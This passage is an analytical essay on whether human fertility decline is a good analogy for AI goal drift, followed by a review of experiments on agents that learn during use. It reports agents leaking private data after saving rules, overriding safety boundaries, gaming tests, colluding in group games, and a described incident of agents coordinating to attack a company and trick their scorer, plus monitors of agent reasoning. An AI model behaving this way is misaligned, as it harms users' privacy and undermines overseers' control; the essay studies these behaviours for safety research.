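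Pope attributes the speed to humans passing on some of what they learn. In most species, nearly everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, and only genes carry over. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

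The estimate is very rough, since it assumes each update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. Even if it were a thousand times too high, though, culture would still be 100 times faster. The speed of Europe's fertility transitions also points to something faster than genetic change.

Pope concludes that AI developers would have to do something very strange to repeat this history: build a learner whose own measure of success ignored human values, let it do billions of times as much learning as the process that shaped it, and leave it unsupervised. In one well-known method that puts one learning process inside another, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. A gap of billions therefore seems unlikely to arise in ordinary training.

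The argument is less convincing for systems that keep learning after release. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a long-term memory. In AI in Context's retelling, Sable changes its own weights and runs as many separate copies. Either version could build up knowledge without a developer checking each step, which meets part of Pope's third condition. If copies shared what they learned, they would also have something like a culture.

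Pope agrees that AI progress could still speed up suddenly, for instance if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. He expects developers to have more warning, because they can experiment with both on existing systems.

We also can't infer the direction of cultural change from its speed. A fast learner may quickly learn to want what its teachers want. Pope's figures help explain how family size could change within a few generations, but they would fit a rise from two children to six as well as a fall from six to two.

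### Why learning within a lifetime is still a concern

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn in the way brains do, agrees with Pope that learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison, but finds it less comforting than Pope does. In this comparison, genes supply something like a reward, which makes food, sex and approval feel good, and the brain learns from it. Developers similarly choose a reward for the network to learn from. In both cases, the learner may end up with goals that differ from the reward.

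A comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that a system trained on a reward won't necessarily want to maximise it, or even know what it is. Suppose a girl works hard at school because she enjoys her teacher's praise. Twenty years later she may care about chemistry for its own sake, and put off having children to run a laboratory where nobody praises her. She could acquire that goal without any new technology. Treating a lifetime as training therefore changes where the mismatch arises but doesn't remove it.

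The same comment traces some of the dispute to an older disagreement in psychology about how much learning within a lifetime matters. It places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who put less weight on such learning. The demographic studies of Belgian villages and of immigrants' daughters both suggest that people learn a great deal about how many children to want. But family size is only one case, and the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever show that some values can change without such learning.

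### Whether natural selection had a target

The phrase "evolution optimised humans for fitness" suggests that fitness played the same role in evolution as a training score does in AI development. The writer Kaj Sotala disputes this with the example of an imagined breeder who prefers light-coloured moths and lets more of them reproduce. The gene variant for light wings goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the variant for dark wings goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for colour, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

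Natural selection also changes direction. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. An AI developer who wants a program to recognise pictures does not reverse the scoring halfway through training. Sotala therefore thinks a system trained steadily towards one aim might keep to it better than people have kept to the aim of reproducing.

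Sotala also doubts that sex was ever enough to produce descendants. Babies die without care, so people needed to want children as well, and they have always weighed that wish against others. Foragers who have to carry their children tend to have smaller families than farmers whose children can work. Some parents also killed or abandoned newborns they could not raise. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, a modern couple who stop at two children may be weighing their wishes much as their ancestors did.

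One reply compares evolution to training a program to play the board game Go. The program may learn a trick that beats weak opponents and drop it when its opponents improve, but the aim is always to win. Moths likewise became darker or lighter because each colour helped them survive at the time. The warning for AI requires only that people keep their old desires while the effects of those desires on reproduction change, not that people acquire strange new ones.

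In response, Sotala separates two claims that people often conflate. Sotala accepts the weaker claim that training a system to pursue an aim in one setting does not guarantee that it will do so in another. But Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect a change so large that the original aim becomes unrecognisable. As evidence, Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

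The fertility evidence clearly supports the weaker claim. Whether it supports the stronger one depends partly on how long low fertility lasts. A couple with one child instead of three still care about children, and nobody would call their behaviour unrecognisable. But modest changes in what individuals do can add up to an extreme outcome over many generations. If each generation were 30% smaller than the last, a population would shrink by 97% in ten generations.

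### Whether humans count as a success

The world's population of more than eight billion is evidence against the view that human minds are a failure by the standards of natural selection. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that they are a spectacular success, with a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually stopped animals from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children as they became more intelligent. Katja Grace reaches a similar view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, although she allows that humanity could still destroy itself.

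Critics of Cannell's essay object that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, not large populations. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of it makes the whole species slightly less fertile. The gene will spread even if the species eventually dies out. On this measure, a person who could raise five children and chooses to have one is not doing well, however many other people there are.

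Population size is also a poor guide to what people want now. It reflects births and survival over many past generations, so it can reach a record high while the average woman has too few children to replace her generation. A comment on Cannell's essay relied on a world fertility rate of 2.3, safely above replacement, but that margin has since almost or entirely disappeared.

Cannell's supporters can answer that groups with large families will eventually replace groups with small ones, though the models of cultural transmission show that this depends on how many children from the large families stay in their group.

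A more basic disagreement is about what happens when people gain more power. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* describes a possible world in which human drives serve reproduction only while the environment stays fairly similar to the ancestral one and people do not become too powerful. In that world, past success would be weak evidence about the future. Soares similarly argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that most parents would still love their children if the children gave up their genomes, so technology that made this possible could let people love their children without passing on any genes.

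*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* considers an extreme case in which a medieval person suddenly gains magical control of the world. One participant in the discussion estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness, and concedes that this leaves a high risk of disaster. The participant expects the real future to be safer because many AI systems would share power, and their differences might average out if each cared even slightly about humanity.

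Averaging works only if the differences are fairly independent, though. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and may well make the same mistake. People's choices about children aren't independent either. Fertility has fallen in countries with very different religions and governments, which would be unlikely if each couple departed from the old pattern at random.

### How much one case can show

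In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, the pessimist brings up human evolution because it is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence. But a single case can show only that something is possible, not how often it happens.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the analogy between evolution and AI training to arguing that the Russo-Ukrainian War must have caused fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. Almost any direct evidence about that war should outweigh the general pattern. Likewise, the analogy might have been useful in 2005, but researchers can now study AI systems themselves. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* adds that ideas about the brain have sometimes helped people understand neural networks, but its author knows of no case where ideas about evolution have.

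These are good reasons not to derive a probability of disaster from the contraception example. Researchers can still use it to decide what to look for, as long as they then check whether AI systems contain the same mechanism.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes breeding as a closer match than natural selection, since a breeder watches the animals and chooses among them for a purpose. Pope relies on the same difference in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a craving for it. Developers can expose a model to the equivalent of ice cream, or of a condom, and penalise the response they don't want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running a careful breeding programme for friendliness, it might not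 break down until far beyond current human abilities.

However, a breeder can select only against behaviour that appears while someone is watching. Offering the animal a new temptation can reveal a craving it already has, but not one it will later acquire from other animals.

### What follows if small families are learned

If people learned to want small families, Yudkowsky and Soares's basic observation still holds, because those learned goals are no closer to genetic fitness than the desire for sex is. But contraception would then be a poor example of fixed motives producing new behaviour when a new option appears, and developers would have to look for problems in what a system learns.

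The role of learning could be good news, because developers choose much of what a model learns from. They select its training data, set its reward, and can restart training if they dislike the result. Parents have far less control, yet the Amish have kept large families for generations among neighbours who live differently, partly by limiting what their children learn from outsiders.

The reassuring reading holds only if a human lifetime corresponds to training, so that the important learning happens while developers are in charge. Developers must also know what goals their choices will produce. People who have tried to shape family size often did not know what effect their efforts would have. In Burkina Faso, for example, the village debates had no measurable effect, and the free radios sometimes reduced contraceptive use. Developers can measure results and try again far more often than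 any campaign could. But even if they remove every flattering answer from the training data, the people who rate the model's answers may still prefer answers that agree with them.

The worrying possibility is that a harmful goal does not exist yet when developers test the system. English couples in 1800, for example, could have used withdrawal to limit their families, but most still had many children. Their great-grandchildren had much the same genes and the same method available, and had far fewer. An observer in 1800 who tested whether couples would adopt a way of avoiding births would have concluded, correctly, that most did not want small families. But the test would not have helped the observer predict what their descendants would learn to want.

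For this reading to apply to AI, four things must be true. The system must keep learning while in use, in ways that affect what it pursues. The change must also last or spread, because a model with fixed weights and no stored memory loses whatever it learned when the conversation ends. Testing must have left out the experiences that would produce the goal. Finally, the goal must be harmful by the developers' standards. A couple who stop at one child have fewer children than natural selection would favour, but they and everyone around them may be happy.

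Rare changes would be particularly hard to catch. Suppose each copy of a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of acquiring a harmful goal. If developers run 1,000 copies for a day, there is a 99% chance that none will acquire it. If a million copies are then in use, about ten will acquire the goal every day. If each of these copies passes the goal on (through shared notes, for example) to more than one other copy before being reset, the goal will spread in the same way as the small-family norm in the models.

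Both readings could be right about the same system. Developers might train it well on carefully chosen data, but it might then learn something harmful from its users. They could reduce this risk by limiting its memory, resetting it regularly, or retesting it after a period of use. If training also gives the system learning habits that can misfire, as people's inherited tendency to copy respected people may have done, developers could look for those habits before release. To find them, they would need to vary what the system experiences, whom it learns from, and what it can do.

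## Experiments on AI systems that learn during use

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, but the system built around the model can keep changing. Agents are language models that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. Besides learning in context, many agents save files between conversations. An agent may keep notes on past tasks, rewrite the instructions it reads each time it starts, or write a small program for one job and reuse it in another. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as popular, especially for agents whose developers can use a model but cannot access its weights.

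Some agents also change their own weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three such research systems, including one that invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them.

Saved files matter most for agents in ordinary use, because an instruction stored in them can last long after the conversation that led to it. If a system acquires bad habits after its developers finish testing it, those files are a likely place to find them.

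### A learning assistant and its frozen copy

Das and colleagues built a test called SEABench around a personal assistant for a fictional woman named Alice. The assistant can read 89 files, including her emails, calendars, bank records and health records. The test has 48 sequences, each with five ordinary tasks, during which the assistant may save what it learns, followed by five safety tests. In each sequence, the assistant can change only its instructions, only its memory or only its tools.

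An automated judge gave the agent feedback on how well it had completed each ordinary job, and the agent could try each one up to three times. It got no feedback on safety. The researchers then switched learning off and gave the safety tests to the agent and, for comparison, to a frozen copy that could not learn. The copy ran on the same model but had none of the saved changes.

The team did this with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which made 720 safety tests. In each test, the agent also had a job to complete. Learning made the agents more capable, raising the share of jobs completed from 35.7% for the frozen copies to 47.2%. But the learning agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the frozen copies failed none.

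Agents that could save tools failed 55.8% of their tests, compared with 38.8% for those that rewrote their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. Among the models, Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8% of the time, Grok 4.3 40.8% and GPT 5.6 Luna 30.0%.

In one case, an agent running on Grok 4.3 that had been handling insurance paperwork saved a permanent instruction to include Alice's full membership numbers in all such work. When Alice later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, its message included her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance.

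### Why the frozen copies never failed

The frozen copy's failure rate is zero because of how the researchers selected the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the frozen copy passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent would fail and the frozen copy would pass. The zero therefore does not measure how safe frozen copies are in general, and the 43.9% is the learning agent's failure rate on tests rewritten to make it fail.

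The researchers similarly filtered the ordinary jobs, looking for ones that led the agent to save a change relevant to the later safety test. An assistant doing random chores for Alice might have saved no such change.

A fairer comparison uses all the versions of the tests that the program tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 versions (32.2%), and their frozen copies failed 833 (24.3%). Both failed 591 versions, only the learning agent failed 514, and only the frozen copy failed 242. So more than half of the learning agents' failures were on versions that their frozen copies also failed.

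Agents behave differently from one run to the next, which probably explains many of the 242 cases and a similar number of the 514. That leaves about 270 extra failures, or 8% of the attempts. This figure may still be too high for ordinary use, because the program wrote these versions while searching for differences between the two copies. To find the true rate, researchers would need to choose tasks without looking at how either copy handled them.

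The wording of some tests also favoured the frozen copy. One included an instruction to apply the agent's "standing preference" for filling gaps in records, as it had on earlier projects, but the frozen copy had no such preference and no earlier projects. In the dinner example, Alice herself asked for the insurance numbers and banking details. I think most people would want an assistant to question that request, but an agent that complied is a weaker example of misalignment than one that leaked the numbers unprompted.

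Errors by the automated judge are a smaller worry. Kimi K2.5 scored every test, including those run on itself, but its safety verdicts matched human verdicts in 68 of 70 cases.

SEABench is good evidence that ordinary feedback can lead an agent to save changes that later cause harm, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

### New goals or rules that reach too far

In most of the examples that Das and colleagues published, the agent seems to have applied a rule too widely. Full insurance numbers belong on an insurance form, but the agent wrongly applied the rule in other settings too. Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, saved a note to present reconstructed information confidently and without disclaimers, and labelled the note a lesson from an earlier failure. It later wrote up the decisions of a workshop that had no minutes, inferring them from who had attended. An agent running on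 GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a hike-planning tool that hid booking references only when someone switched that option on.

The agents were presumably trying to satisfy the user and the judge all along, and they learned that complete, confident answers did so. This does not require a new goal. It resembles a couple who have always wanted respect and find that having few children now brings it.

Learning may also have strengthened a goal the agent already had. Another model labelled the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before it answered. The share of cases in which Kimi K2.5 overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% in the frozen copies to 39.2% in the learning agents, and the share in which it kept a claim it could not support rose from 43.3% to 69.6%. These results are consistent with an agent that has both completeness and caution as goals and has started to favour completeness.

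An agent that had constructed a goal of disclosure, and valued it for its own sake, should share private details in situations that its saved rule did not cover. It should also look for another way to share them when someone blocked the first, and keep sharing them after users stopped rewarding disclosure. SEABench did not test for any of these behaviours.

Developers can read a bad rule in a file and delete it, but a goal might lead the agent to write the same rule again.

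### Memories that weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues found larger changes in older models. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before these rounds, and 54.4% with the summary in its context. The researchers then told it to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised refusals to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

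This experiment also shows little sign of a new goal. The strategies were about fixing bugs, and an agent that has just read pages of advice on finishing coding tasks may simply be more inclined to finish the next one.

In another experiment, the team wrote 40 short histories of past cases and gave them to agents as memories. One history made reassurance look like a reliable way to please patients, and the agent then told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often harmed the user or the company by repeating whatever had worked before. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases. Because the team made up the histories, the experiment shows what agents do with misleading memories, but not how often they form them.

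A third experiment let the memories build up over 100 simulated conversations with customers. The agent's behaviour was steady until about the sixtieth conversation, then changed. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The result comes from one simulation with ten test questions, but it suggests that a single event can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

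An AI system can learn without the model drawing a conclusion. Shao and colleagues also used a program that rearranges an agent's steps to improve its coding scores. The winning arrangement produced three answers and picked the best. With this arrangement, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a mock-up. The model's weights had not changed, and it had no memories of earlier tasks.

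The results for saved tools are harder to interpret. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The experiment had no frozen copy for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this comes from reusing tools and how much from the models' ordinary tendency to write insecure code.

### Misbehaviour from examples in context

A model can also start to misbehave within a single conversation. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 other questions. They presented the same text either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents to consult.

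Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave misaligned replies when the advice was presented as documents, but it did so about 30 percentage points more often when the advice was presented as its own earlier answers. The difference also appeared on questions unrelated to money or danger. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support.

Misaligned replies depended on whether the model took the text as behaviour to continue. Telling it to carry on in the style of the documents raised the share of misaligned replies from zero to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents of equal length had no effect. Adding a system message, a high-priority instruction from the developer, that marked the text as untrusted evidence eliminated the misaligned replies.

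Gemini had probably learned in training how to play many kinds of character, and the eight examples determined which one it played. It seems unlikely that the examples gave it a new goal. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect, which supports this interpretation. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They say their results also fit ordinary instruction-following, and they don't claim to have identified the mechanism inside the model.

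Feedback within a conversation can have a similar effect. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview could start to game their tasks, scoring well without doing what the task was for, after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts. In *COBALT* (2026), models wrote programs and received some incorrect test results. A model should keep a correct program when the test is wrong, but even the latest models often changed theirs to fit the feedback.

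### When learning changes the weights

New weights seem a more natural place for a new goal, because they affect everything a model does. In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could also make it misbehave on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and it looks as though the model has learned to be bad in general.

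Later work casts doubt on the idea that models trained on bad data absorb bad intentions from it. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on harmless preferences, such as tastes in art. One of them gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent replies, compared with 4.0% in another study that used deliberately bad code. If harmless data has about the same effect as bad data, the effect doesn't show that the model absorbed bad intentions.

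The change can also be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move models into misalignment and back. A goal that a system held for its own sake should probably be more stable.

Learning through weights can still be unsafe. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in every model that trained on problems it had written itself, even though the problems contained nothing harmful. Further safety training recovered only a little of the loss. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples made four models behave worse on related questions but mostly not on others, so a general safety test could easily miss the change.

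### How behaviour spreads between agents

Small families could spread only because people learned from each other. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied both an agent that learns from its own results and groups of agents that learn from one another.

In the first experiment, an agent could answer maths problems directly or pay a little more to run code. The researchers had trained some versions to use code where appropriate. They then gave the agents easy problems, where code was usually a waste of money, and tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, the version that had started with 57.3% code use on hard problems was down to 17.2%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%. This is another case of a rule applied too widely, because the agent learned that code was usually a waste of money on easy problems and then used it less on hard ones too.

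In the second, eight agents played a game over three rounds. In each round an agent could collude or stay out. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. Those who stayed out kept what they had. All the agents could see the others' choices and the results.

The researchers had trained some of the agents not to collude, and this helped at first. When success required four colluders, one training method cut collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. But collusion then rose from round to round when two or four colluders were enough. In one game, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing.

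Han and colleagues describe this as alignment giving way to a new norm. A simpler explanation also fits. If p is the chance that collusion succeeds, a colluder's money changes on average by a factor of

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p

This is above 1 when p is more than one half. An agent that wanted money from the start should therefore stay out while it doubts the others and join once it has seen them succeed, even though its goal hasn't changed. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation, since those that stayed out at first cited a lack of information and later referred to how many others had joined. The experiment was also small. The percentages are consistent with seven games of eight agents each, or 56 decisions per round.

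Training held up better in a third experiment, in which two groups of agents bargained over a number. Agents trained to stick to their side seldom drifted from it over six rounds, while untrained agents drifted more and more. An agent was also more likely to abandon its side when that side was heavily outnumbered, which resembles conformity.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, removed most of the reasons to prefer one behaviour over another. They paired LLM agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. They could remember only their own last five rounds and were not told they belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and so did groups of 200.

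Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no clear preference on their first choice. When agents had two letters to choose from, the bias appeared by an agent's third interaction. Agents responded differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had succeeded, and their conversations amplified the difference. A developer who tested a single agent with an empty memory would have found no bias.

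The researchers also added agents that always chose the losing letter. A large enough minority of these could convert the whole group, and fewer were needed when the other agents were less inclined to choose the winning letter. So a few copies with a fixed habit could in principle change many others. But the converted agents earned points for agreeing and had no reason to care which letter they used. Agents with a reason to refuse might be much harder to convert.

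Something similar has happened outside such games. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how a program scored their assigned task so that they could trick it. Most of them therefore seem to have learned from other agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

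METR also found a convention that spread by copying. One agent set up a mailbox for messages to itself, and another looked at it, reasoned that it would be useful and made its own. But two agents had invented mailboxes independently, so similar behaviour does not prove that agents learned it from each other.

Humans can also produce what looks like a culture of agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined the timing of posts. Agents on the site normally act on a regular cycle, so irregular gaps suggest that a person intervened. Li concluded that humans had driven most of the viral stories.

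### Separating a latent disposition from an acquired one

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new option revealed a person's wish or helped to create it, because nobody can rerun a life without the conversations that came before a decision. They can run something close to that experiment on AI systems.

Suppose an assistant has spent three months learning from Alice and has just gained access to her bank. It starts moving money between her accounts without asking her. Developers could run three tests.

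| Test | Suggests a latent disposition | Suggests an acquired one |
|---|---|---|
| Give a frozen copy the same access to the bank | It moves money at once | It asks first |
| Erase everything the assistant has saved | It still moves money | It asks first |
| Give the saved files to a different model | The other model asks first | The other model moves money too |

Often, both the new option and learning will contribute to the increase. For example, a frozen copy might move money without asking in 2% of cases before it has access through the bank's new system and in 12% with that access, while the experienced assistant does so in 40%. The new option would then account for 10 percentage points of the increase and learning for 28.

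SEABench ran part of the first test. It gave its frozen copies the same requests as the learning agents, but not the tools those agents had written. A saved tool is something learned, but it also gives an agent a new option. A frozen copy with the hiking tool might have shown the same booking references, in which case the cause would be the tool rather than a change in how the agent handled privacy. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they traced failures to the learning process as a whole, and that attributing a failure to a particular saved item would require comparing two agents that differ only in that item.

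Agents that changed their memory failed 70.0% of their tests when they ran on Kimi K2.5, but only 18.8% when they ran on Grok 4.3. Each model wrote its own notes, so Grok may have written more careful ones or been better at ignoring bad ones. Moving the notes between models would help to explain the difference. If Grok failed as often with Kimi's notes as Kimi had, the first explanation would be right.

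A long memory might change behaviour whatever it contains, so developers should also test an irrelevant memory of the same length, much as Liu and colleagues did with their safe documents. Erasing the memory is a valid test only if the agent has not copied it elsewhere or passed it to another agent. If the agent learned by updating its weights, there is no file to erase, so developers would have to restore the old weights and train a second model on the same experiences to see whether it changed in the same way.

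The third test is also less clear than it appears in the table. Almost any capable model will follow a note that says to move money without asking. If a second model does so, this shows that the note is enough to cause the behaviour, but both models may share a latent tendency to trust their notes.

The three tests locate the cause of the behaviour, but none of them can show that an agent has acquired a goal. To find out whether the saved files hold a narrow rule or something more like an aim, developers would have to put the agent in situations the files don't mention and see what it does.

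### What testing before release can establish

A test of a finished model can show how it behaves with a given option in the situations that developers thought to include. If a frozen copy passed 720 safety tests chosen at random, its failure rate on similar tasks would probably be below about 0.4%. The researchers didn't choose SEABench's tests at random, so it can't support that conclusion.

Even with a proper random sample, developers could infer little about an agent that keeps learning, because its future notes will depend on users they have never met.

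An agent's tendency to learn the wrong lessons exists before release, so developers can test for it. They can give the agent months of simulated work, read what it saves, and compare it with a frozen copy. Results so far suggest that such tests would detect it. Kimi K2.5 often turned a shortcut for one job into a general assumption, while Grok 4.3 more often kept explicit safeguards. Developers could also vary the feedback, because an agent told only whether it finished the job may learn different rules from one that is also told when it has shared too much.

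Such tests can be too short to reveal a problem. The customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds would have passed a test that stopped at the fiftieth conversation. If each conversation has a 1% chance of teaching an agent a bad lesson, a 50-conversation simulation will miss it about 60% of the time. Ten such simulations will all miss it less than 1% of the time, if they are independent and the simulated customers behave like real ones. Developers can also include the events they worry about, such as an unreasonable customer who leaves a glowing review.

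Monitoring can also continue after release. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer is sent. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs when the problem lay in the instructions or the memory, but only 55% when it lay in a saved tool, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the program it then runs leaks data. Someone therefore has to check the tool's program or its output.

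Agents that can exchange messages also need testing in groups. In the letter game, groups developed a bias that single agents had not shown on their first choice. Whether collusion spread depended on how many agents had to join before it benefited them. A developer could vary that number, or add a few badly behaved agents, and see how far the behaviour spreads before releasing a million copies.
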